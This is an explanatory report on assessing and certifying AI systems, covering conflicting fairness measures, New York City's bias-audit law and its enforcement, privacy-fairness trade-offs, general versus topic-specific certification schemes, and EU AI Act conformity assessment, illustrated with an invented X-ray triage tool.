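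Under the **four-fifths rule**, US agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer meets the rule with 40 women but not with 39. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

The impact ratio does not account for who was qualified, so software that picked applicants at random would score very well on it. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. If a hypothetical diagnostic tool finds 90% of collapsed lungs in group B and 95% in group A, the ratio of detection rates is about 0.95, above the four-fifths threshold. A medical scheme that applied the four-fifths rule to detection rates would therefore pass the tool, even though it misses collapsed lungs twice as often in group B (10%) as in group A (5%).

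### Why fairness measures conflict

A scheme owner might hope to avoid choosing a measure by demanding equality on all of them. Simple arithmetic usually rules this out.

A second invented test uses 1,000 scans from each of two groups. The base rate of collapsed lungs, meaning the share of scans that show one, is 10% in one group and 5% in the other. In this example, the scheme requires a 10% miss rate and 50% precision (the share of flags that are correct) in both groups.

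| Second invented test | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 100 | 50 |
| Correct flags (90% of these) | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms (equal to correct flags) | 90 | 45 |
| Scans without a collapsed lung | 900 | 950 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 4.7% |

At 50% precision, each group has as many false alarms as correct flags, 90 in the first group and 45 in the second. The false-positive rates must therefore differ. If the scheme set a 10% false-positive rate for both groups, the second group would have 95 false alarms, and 50% precision would require 95 correct flags when only 50 patients have a collapsed lung. With 45 correct flags, precision would fall to 32%.

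In general, with base rate *b*, precision *v* and miss rate *m*,

false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and miss rate for two groups, but the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than the other, its false-positive rates for the two groups must differ, unless it never raises a false alarm.

Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that one such program, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants because it wrongly rated them high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high rating was about equally predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true when recorded reoffending differs between the groups. Kleinberg and colleagues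 proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: a given score means the same risk in every group, the average score among people who have the outcome is the same in every group, and so is the average score among people who do not.

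### Who should choose the measure

A scheme therefore has to choose, and it helps to consider whom each error harms. A defendant whom COMPAS wrongly rates as dangerous may lose his freedom. A false alarm from the X-ray tool makes the other patients in the queue wait somewhat longer, while a miss harms only the patient who was missed. So for this invented tool, a limit on the miss rate in each group makes more sense than equal false-positive rates.

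Choosing a measure of bias is a judgement about whose interests count, and not everyone has the standing to make it. The company that develops a tool could pick whichever measure the tool passes. An assessor knows how to measure error rates, but nobody has authorised it to weigh one patient's interests against another's. Legislators have the clearest authority, though they rarely set acceptable error rates for a particular use. A hospital answers to its own patients, but a certificate meant for many hospitals cannot reflect each one's preferences.

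The scheme owner's most defensible course is probably to consult patients and radiologists, choose a measure before anyone runs the test, and publish the reasons, all within the limits of discrimination law. European standards bodies, which are preparing a standard on bias, face the same task. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists definitions of fairness and the choices and assumptions behind them, and a scheme owner could use it as a checklist.

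### New York City's bias audit

New York City has made one measure of bias compulsory. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people.

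The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This comparison can miss disparities when an employer interviews only the top 5%, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different interview rates.

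An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either, although one of them usually pays the auditor's fee. The employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use is a separate violation.

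New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for its bias audits. An employer whose tool advances women at a tenth of the rate of men complies as long as it publishes the figures, though it may break other laws. In conformity assessment terms, the law's specified requirements cover measurement and disclosure but not the tool's fairness. A published audit shows only that somebody calculated the ratios, but some employers and vendors have presented theirs as proof that a tool is free of bias.

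A single selection can noticeably change the impact ratio for a small category. In the city's worked example, the tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women who apply, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, which in this example would remove the ratios for three of the 14 combined categories. They must still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for those categories.

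The same example has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues propose testing how much such gaps matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. The example reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51, and if it had selected them all, it would be 1.27. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing data make the published 0.84 less certain than it appears.

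### What the published audits contain

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) was the first large check on compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the required audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

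The other 95% may not have broken the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also have a reason to keep them private, since lawyers can use a low ratio against them in court. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

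Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier figure less than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low. The more ratios an auditor calculates, the more likely it is that one falls below 0.8 by chance.

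The quality of the data is more worrying. Demographic data were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if they resembled the applicants whose group is known. Some auditors used artificial test data, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit based on random scores doesn't test the tool, so it would find hardly any bias even if the tool were biased.

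### Why the law is narrow, and what critics say

Local Law 144 applies to employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. In its notice of the final rules, the city says that it revised the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus" and that the calculations follow federal guidelines. The city therefore did not have to invent a measure, and employers already knew the one it used. Auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because results for such small groups can be statistically unreliable.

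Critics reply that the definition lets employers decide whether the law applies to them. Two companies can use identical software, but only the one that gives it the most weight needs an audit. According to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, industry lobbying shaped this definition and helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audit. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) also discusses the limited range of groups and the reliability of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who wrote it, work for a company that makes software for these audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

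The objection about scope is the strongest, because even a perfect measure of bias would not help an applicant whose employer has decided that it needs no audit. The city could fix this without regulating vendors by requiring every employer that uses screening software to declare it and to justify any exemption it claims.

### The Comptroller's audit and the changes of 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The reviewers interviewed officials, read procedures and made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. They also rechecked 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had examined.

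According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the hotline misrouted 75% of the test calls, and they never reached the department. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting.

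The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their employer, DCI Consulting, performs bias audits. The department declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. This answer is weak because applicants often cannot tell that software screened them, so the lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance.

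Enforcement may now become stricter. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, and his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but none of these changes sets a minimum score that tools must reach.

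Federal policy has moved the other way. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and the federal personnel office dropped its references to the guidelines on 31 July. The EEOC plans to rescind them, and its agenda projected final action in November, according to the National Law Review. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to abolish the workforce reports from which Local Law 144 takes its categories of sex and race. New York can keep using impact ratios, but it may have to define the categories itself. Employers might publish low ratios more readily if they no longer feared a federal investigation, or they might stop caring about the ratios.

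### Sensitive data for detecting bias in the EU

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each, as the gaps in New York's audits show. In the EU, the GDPR treats ethnicity, health, religion and some other characteristics as special categories of data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. Sex and age are not on that list, so bias by sex or age is easier to test for.

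The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Amendments that came into force in the summer of 2026 extend this permission to other AI systems and models, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The processing must be strictly necessary. An organisation must first consider using non-sensitive or synthetic data, and it must replace names with pseudonyms, restrict access and sharing, and delete the data in good time. The amendments permit such processing but do not require anyone to look for bias.

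The invented X-ray tool would probably count as high-risk anyway, so the wider basis matters more for products such as a chatbot that gives health advice. The conditions would still affect the company's test. Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups. Synthetic scans could not show how well the tool works on real patients in group B, so the company has a good case for using real data. How much it needs depends on the measure. To double the number of collapsed lungs in group B to 200, it would need to screen about 20,000 scans, but would need the ethnicity of only the roughly 1,000 patients found to have a collapsed lung. If the scheme also required equal false-positive rates, the company would need the ethnicity of patients without one too, so data on far more people would be "strictly necessary".

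## One property at a time or all together

Safety, security, privacy and bias require different tests, so a scheme owner can write a separate scheme for each or cover them all in one. A topic-specific scheme, such as the EUCC for the security of IT products, assesses one property. A general scheme assesses several trustworthiness properties under one set of rules.

Sector rules apply to a field of use and can cover one property or several. ISO/PAS 8800 covers only safety in road vehicles, while EU law on medical devices sets requirements on safety, performance and IT security. The invented X-ray tool would have to meet the medical device rules whether its maker held one other certificate or four.

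### The case for separate schemes

One argument for topic-specific schemes is that each property needs different assessment methods. To assess the invented tool's safety, an assessor needs scans with confirmed collapsed lungs and a record of what radiologists do with the results. A security assessor needs people who try to break the tool, a privacy assessor needs the list of training scans, and a bias assessor needs to know which group each patient belongs to. Some methods are also much more mature than others. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications against the EU expert group's seven requirements. It found established measures for fairness but offers only starting points for the other six.

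Different methods can still fit into one scheme. Forster and colleagues identified 95 technical methods for theirs, covering properties from explainability to security. Methods can also share data. For example, an assessor can use scans of the same 500 collapsed lungs to measure both the invented tool's overall miss rate and how that rate differs between groups. Two separate assessors might each have to collect the scans.

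Testing each property also takes different expertise. Someone who can break into a hospital server may not know how to estimate an error rate in a small group of patients. One certification body can hire several specialists, but a single reviewer still has to understand all their reports well enough to sign one final decision.

A narrow claim is also easier to check and compare. A hospital can compare "misses fewer than 10% of collapsed lungs" with the same claim for a rival tool, but it cannot do this with "trustworthy". However, people treat narrow claims as broader than they are, as some New York employers did with their bias audits. A hospital could just as easily mistake a security certificate for a general endorsement.

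Finally, a topic-specific scheme can start before the others are ready. Even the general scheme of Forster and colleagues grew in stages, beginning with transparency and reliability and later adding human oversight, safety and security. Data governance was to come next, followed by fairness and privacy. Starting early is risky because the properties left until last, in this case fairness and privacy, may be the ones that matter most to the people an AI system affects. Once buyers accept the early certificates, companies have less reason to press for the rest.

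### The case for a general scheme

Supporters of general schemes reply that the properties interact. Suppose the company retrains the invented tool with differential privacy. The new version misses 24 of the 400 collapsed lungs in group A, up from 20, and 18 of the 100 in group B, up from 10. Overall, it misses 42 of 500, or 8.4%. A safety assessor who applies a 10% limit to the overall observed rate would pass the new version, and a privacy assessor would prefer it to the old one. Neither would notice that the miss rate in group B had nearly doubled.

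A bias assessor would notice, however, if they tested the new version. Separate schemes can therefore detect interactions if all the assessors test the same version and repeat their tests after a relevant change. But these schemes cannot determine how many missed collapsed lungs a gain in privacy is worth. A general scheme cannot either, unless its rules specify who decides. Schmitz, Akila and colleagues wrote in *The why and how of trustworthy AI* (2022) that a product assessment cannot generally resolve such conflicts. They would leave the decision to the organisation's policies and to a committee accountable for it.

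Separate schemes can also miss harms that involve more than one property. In the invented hospital, radiologists who had come to rely on the tool overlooked half of the collapsed lungs it did not flag. If they overlook half in each group, they miss 10 of the 400 patients in group A and five of the 100 in group B, so patients in group B are twice as likely to be overlooked. A safety assessor who counts all overlooked patients together would miss this difference, as would a bias assessor who tests only the program and not how radiologists use it. A general scheme makes it more likely that somebody checks both the radiologists' errors and the difference between groups. But it can still miss other problems, and a long list of properties may make buyers think that it covers everything.

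The last premise is about cost and clarity. Four schemes could require the company to describe the same system and data four times, and the hospital would receive four certificates with different scopes and expiry dates. A general scheme avoids this repetition, but it can make companies pay for tests they do not need, such as a privacy test for a program that checks car parts for scratches and handles no personal data. One certificate is also easier to read than four, but only because it contains less information.

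### Measured interactions

The best-known measurements concern differential privacy. According to *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026), Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that it can reduce accuracy more for underrepresented groups. The likely reason is that the added noise can obscure what a group's records have in common when there are few of them.

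Later results are mixed. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, 2025) tested the suggestion that developers could remove the unequal effect by choosing training settings specifically for the private model. This did not work reliably, although it could give a better balance between accuracy and fairness. Trying out settings also leaks some private information. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) reports that when image generators were trained with differential privacy, image quality sometimes fell more for underrepresented groups, but a group's rarity did not fully explain how much it fell.

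Differential privacy can even improve a fairness score by making a system less accurate. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) describes tests in which accuracy fell across the subgroups, which sometimes narrowed the gaps between them. Suppose the invented tool's miss rates rose from 5% and 10% to 15% and 17%. The gap would shrink from five percentage points to two. Under a bias scheme that allowed a gap of at most three points, the old version would fail and the new one would pass, even though the new one misses more cases in both groups. A topic-specific bias scheme therefore needs a limit on each group's miss rate as well as on the gap.

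In language models the effect depends on what the evaluator measures. Tenorio and colleagues studied VaultGemma-1B, the only publicly available language model whose developers had used differential privacy throughout its initial training, with *ε* = 2. They compared it with two ordinary models from Google's Gemma family:

- **Scoring sentences.** The researchers checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one without the stereotype. A neutral model would do so 50% of the time. On one collection of sentence pairs the private model did so 58% of the time, and the others 63% and 64%.
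- **Completing text.** The results were mixed. In one test, the private model's completions differed in tone between men and women by an average of 2.2 percentage points, against 0.4 for both other models. In another test it had the smallest difference.
- **Classifying people and answering questions.** Accuracy was often close to guessing, so these tests showed little about bias.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of privacy, because one of the ordinary models was the same size as VaultGemma-1B but from a newer generation, and the other was from the same generation but twice as large. Still, an assessor who used only the sentence test would have reported that privacy reduces bias, a conclusion the other tests do not support.

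Protecting privacy can also make a language model less useful. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) reports that when developers adapted existing models to new tasks, differential privacy made membership inference harder but reduced the models' usefulness, by an amount that varied greatly with the method of adaptation. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) describes privacy, usefulness and fairness as a three-way frontier, on which a developer can improve one only by giving up some of another.

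The clearest figures for robustness are older and come from classifying photographs. Cohen and colleagues found in 2019 that their classifier lost much of its accuracy when they added the extra noise needed for stronger guarantees, but we can infer little from this about how much performance today's language models would lose if made more robust.

The properties interact, but the direction and size of the effect vary with the model, the group and the measure. Scheme owners therefore cannot use a standard table to calculate how a privacy measure affects bias, and someone has to measure both privacy and bias on the same version of the model.

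### Certified parts and the whole

AISI Japan makes a different argument for looking at the whole. Certification bodies now certify organisations, people and products separately, but a user wants to know whether the resulting service is trustworthy. Inferring this from the certificates of each part is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have the properties of its parts. Combining the best version of each part also may not produce the best whole. The group concludes that assessors should work from the top down as well as from the bottom up, and that somebody has to design how the separate schemes fit together.

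The argument is sound but limited, and the example of the invented hospital illustrates this. Engineers build safe systems from certified parts, but they also check how the parts work together.

However, the fallacy is about the parts of a system, while the choice between topic-specific and general schemes is about its properties. A safety scheme that tests the tool and the radiologists together would meet the group's objection, but a general scheme that tests the program alone for safety, security, privacy and bias would not. The argument is therefore a better reason to assess a system's parts together than to combine all the properties in one scheme.

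### Three ways to combine the results

Suppose assessors score the invented tool and an invented rival from 0 to 100 on each property, with higher scores for better results:

| Invented scores | X-ray tool | Rival tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 80 | 70 |
| Security | 95 | 70 |
| Privacy | 90 | 75 |
| Bias | 40 | 70 |
| Average | 76 | 71 |
| Verdict if the average must be at least 70 | Pass | Pass |
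| Verdict if every score must be at least 60 | Fail | Pass |

A **weighted score** multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up. With equal weights, the X-ray tool ranks above its rival because its good security offsets its bias. A tool that scored 0 for bias and 100 for everything else would average 75 and still pass. The scheme owner could prevent this by raising the weight for bias above 30%, but could not do the same for all four properties because the weights must add up to 100%. A pass mark above 75 would fail any tool with a zero, but a tool that scored 10 for bias could still average 77.5.

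The scores are also doubtful. Someone has to decide how many points to deduct for a leaked scan and how many for a missed collapsed lung, and no measurement can show that the two deductions are right. The final number looks precise but depends heavily on these choices.

A **minimum for every property** prevents one result from offsetting another, and it needs no common scale. However, a single narrow failure can exclude a tool that is excellent in every other respect. A tool that meets every limit is also more likely to fail a test by chance as the number of tests grows. If each of four independent tests correctly passes such a tool 95% of the time, the tool will pass all four only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If the limits conflict, meeting them all may be impossible.

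A **published profile** gives the level for each property without combining them, as Raza and colleagues do with their eight dimensions. A hospital that mostly treats patients from group B can then see that the rival tool suits it better. But the hospital has to weigh the results itself, and a small hospital may have nobody able to do so.

A scheme can combine a minimum, which keeps out tools that nobody should use, with a profile, which helps buyers choose among the rest. This seems the best arrangement for the invented tool. Weighted scores are better suited to a company's internal priorities than to a certificate, because a certificate should not let a vendor make up for unequal treatment with better encryption.

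### Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the most detailed general approaches. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, where it was written, first published it in German in 2021. The guideline covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

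The assessor first estimates how much damage a failure in each dimension could cause, and rates the need for protection as low, medium or high. Dimensions rated low need no further work. Reliability can never be rated low, because a system whose errors did not matter could just as well give random answers. For each dimension rated medium or high, the assessor analyses the risks, sets criteria for an acceptable result, and checks whether documents, tests and planned processes show that the system meets them.

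The catalogue then combines the dimensions by a rule that resembles a minimum with a narrow exception:

- If an unacceptable risk remains in any dimension with a medium or high rating, the assessor must not call the system trustworthy.
- If the remaining risks are acceptable but not negligible, the system can still pass, but only if somebody plausibly shows that they are hard to avoid because requirements conflict, and justifies the priorities chosen.
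- If all the remaining risks are negligible, the system passes.

For the invented tool, strong security could not make up for an unacceptable miss rate in group B. If the assessor found the rate acceptable but not negligible, the company would need to show a real conflict between lowering it and meeting another goal. It could not do so if it had neglected to train the tool on enough scans from group B, but it might if lowering the rate required so many extra flags that other urgent patients waited too long.

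The catalogue sets no general numerical limits, because a limit that suits one use would be too lax or too strict for another. For data protection, it mentions privacy budgets such as *ε* as a possible criterion, but the target must be chosen and justified case by case. Two tools could therefore both be judged "trustworthy" after meeting very different limits, and two assessors could disagree about whether a conflict was unavoidable.

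The work involved is another problem. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) applied the catalogue to a program that reads emotions from faces for an interactive film. The assessment covered only reliability and fairness, and skipped other dimensions with a medium rating for lack of time. The process still improved the program. The original data had been insufficient to compare demographic groups, and technical tests revealed reliability problems that a review of documents alone could have missed. But the program met the criteria in two of six dimensions, which is not enough for an overall verdict under the catalogue's rule.

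### AI Verify and the Singapore pilot

AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that Singapore launched in 2022, covers 11 principles. It combines technical tests with questions about a company's processes and produces a report without an overall pass mark. The foundation that runs it belongs to the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

In February 2025 the foundation and the agency launched a pilot to learn how to test generative AI in real use. They paired organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or about to be, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the model inside it. The foundation's reason was that an application adds data sources and other software to the model, and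 each can fail. Tolerance for errors also varies, because a made-up answer matters more in a hospital than on a company's internal helpdesk.

More than 33 companies from ten industries took part, and the organisers published 17 case studies in May 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. One finding, reported by TechNode Global, was that risks often depend on the industry, culture, language and organisation. Testers found it hard to narrow these risks down to specific tests. The organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout. They found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency.

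The participants had worked in a general programme and found that they needed more specific tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that they wanted two testers who examine the same system to reach the same result. Some asked for standards for single measures, such as the accuracy of a summary or a translation, and for benchmarks for particular uses. Some also wanted accreditation for testing firms, and one complained that testing was costly and complex for organisations without large security budgets.

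The foundation then produced voluntary guidelines, the Starter Kit, which at first covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. Bias had no separate heading. The pilot involved volunteers and did not compare general with topic-specific schemes, so it shows what testers found difficult but not which type of scheme finds more faults.

### Common rules, separate tests

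The arguments on both sides support a mixed design, which the EU is also using for the AI Act. Common rules would cover what every assessor needs: a description of the system and its version, its intended use, a risk analysis, logs and technical documents. Each property would then have its own tests, limits and specialists. The scheme of Forster and colleagues already uses this design, with five general objectives and separate objectives for each property.

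For the invented tool, the company would write one technical file, and four teams would test the same version of the program. If the company retrained the tool to improve privacy, the common rules would require it to repeat the safety and bias tests. The company would also have to name the person who accepted any loss in detection and publish that person's reasons. The certificate would show a result for each property, and the tool would have to meet a minimum for each one.

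The main weakness of the Fraunhofer catalogue is that common rules do not make the limits comparable. Schmitz and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea of protection profiles from the Common Criteria, by defining classes of AI use and setting more detailed criteria for each. For example, a profile for tools that rank emergency scans could set a fixed limit on missed cases in every group of patients. Each profile would have to be written by people who know that use, since radiologists could not write the one for software that screens job applicants.

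## How EU law presumes conformity from standards

The EU's AI Act sets common rules for high-risk AI systems and leaves most of the tests and limits to standards. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system. A provider that follows a suitable standard gains a **presumption of conformity**, which means authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not.

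### From a general requirement to a test

EU product law has worked this way since 1985. The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act it has six steps:

1. The Act states a requirement in general terms. Article 15, for example, demands "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figures.
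2. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for standards that supply the detail.
3. Experts draft them in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, and outsiders can comment on the drafts in a public enquiry.
4. The Commission reviews the finished text. Its checklist asks, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible.
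5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, following the standard has no special legal effect.
6. A provider applies the cited standard and can rely on the presumption.

Suppose a cited standard specified that test data must include at least 200 positive cases from each patient group to be "sufficiently representative" under Article 10. The invented X-ray tool would fall short, because its test included only 100 cases of collapsed lung in group B. The company could test more patients or, since harmonised standards are voluntary, try to convince the authorities that 100 cases are enough. If it chose the second option, Article 17 would require it to document what it did instead of following the standard.

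If the clause only required providers to choose and justify their own minimum, the company could choose 100 and get the same presumption of conformity. A provider has to meet only what the clause requires to gain the presumption, however little that is.

A cited standard can lose its status if the European Parliament or a member state objects that it does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

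### How the requirements cover the four properties

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes of July 2026. Its requirements cover safety, security, privacy and bias unevenly:

| Property | Main provisions | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Risk management (Article 9), human oversight (14), accuracy and robustness (15) | Which remaining risks are acceptable |
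| Security | Resistance to attacks, including poisoned data and altered inputs (15) | How strong an attack the system must withstand |
| Bias | Examination of the data for bias, and measures against it (10) | Which measure to use, and how large a gap is tolerable |
| Privacy | No requirement of its own | How much a model may reveal about its training data |

The remaining articles support all four. They require technical documentation, logs, instructions for use and the quality management system.

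Article 9 of the Act comes closest to the conditions for an assessable requirement. Providers must test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", but they choose both themselves before testing. They also judge, in the first instance, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires them to consider how the requirements interact, so a company that retrained its tool to improve security could not ignore the effect on missed cases.

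For bias, the Act mostly regulates data rather than results. The maker of the invented X-ray tool would have to look for biases in its scans and take appropriate measures against any it finds. The instructions for use must state the tool's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". But the Act doesn't specify whether missing 10% of collapsed lungs in group B and 5% in group A is acceptable.

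The Act addresses privacy only indirectly, unlike safety, security and bias. Data protection law still applies, and providers have to record where personal data came from and why it was first collected. Article 15 mentions "confidentiality attacks", which would include an attempt to extract training scans. But if the company's image generator reproduced a real patient's ribcage in ordinary use, without any attack, only the general duty to manage risks to fundamental rights would clearly apply. Standards are unlikely to fill this gap soon. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists JTC 21's main projects as of July, and none of them is specifically about privacy.

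### Three assessment routes

Article 43 determines who checks a system before it goes on the market. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the route depends on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification or emotion recognition | Internal control if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
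| The seven other areas in Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy | Internal control |
| Products under the sector laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The sector's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added |

**Internal control**, set out in Annex VI, is a first-party assessment. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system in use match that documentation.

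Under Annex VII, a **notified body** assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data, demand more evidence and run its own tests. If other checks prove insufficient, it can also ask for access to the model. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then audits the provider periodically.

On every conformity assessment route, the provider itself signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, so the marking alone does not mean that an independent body examined the system. If a notified body took part, buyers will see its identification number after the CE marking.

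If no harmonised standards or common specifications are available when the obligations begin, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body, including those that would have qualified for internal control.

### A hiring tool and the X-ray tool

Employment is one of the areas listed in Annex III, but an AI system used there is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks job applicants would not, because it evaluates people's suitability from their personal data. Under the Act, this is profiling, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

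The provider sets up its quality management system, analyses the risks, examines the data for bias, and tests the program against limits it has chosen. It then writes the technical file, completes internal control, signs the declaration, applies the CE marking and registers the program. No outside assessor has to see the results. If the program's impact ratio for women is 0.7, the provider decides whether it can justify that figure in its risk management. New York's law does require an independent audit, but its weakness is that it sets no pass mark.

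Employers that use the program must tell applicants about it. A city council would also have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but an ordinary private employer would not.

The invented X-ray tool falls under EU law on medical devices, which puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment into class IIa or higher. Devices in those classes must be assessed by a notified body. The AI Act also classes the tool as high-risk, because it needs third-party assessment under a sector law listed in Annex I. The company can combine the two sets of tests and must write a single technical file. The notified body that examines the device also checks that it meets the AI Act's requirements, and may ask to see the 200,000 training scans.

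An independent body therefore assesses a medical tool that reorders a queue, while the developer of hiring software that can keep someone out of a job assesses its own product. This difference has more to do with the history of product regulation than with the size of the possible harm, because notified bodies already existed for medical devices but not for hiring software.

### What changed in 2026

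The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which the Official Journal published on 24 July. The regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In an earlier text, the Council of the EU attributed the changes to delays in both the standards and the national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment.

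The most important change delays the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The hiring tool therefore has to comply eight months before the X-ray tool, which until August 2028 only has to meet the medical device rules and other existing law.

The amendments also clarify that AI that only improves convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A company could not use this exception for the X-ray tool by calling it a way to organise radiologists' work, because the tool is itself a medical device and its failure could delay urgent treatment. A product is also not classed as high-risk if it needs third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

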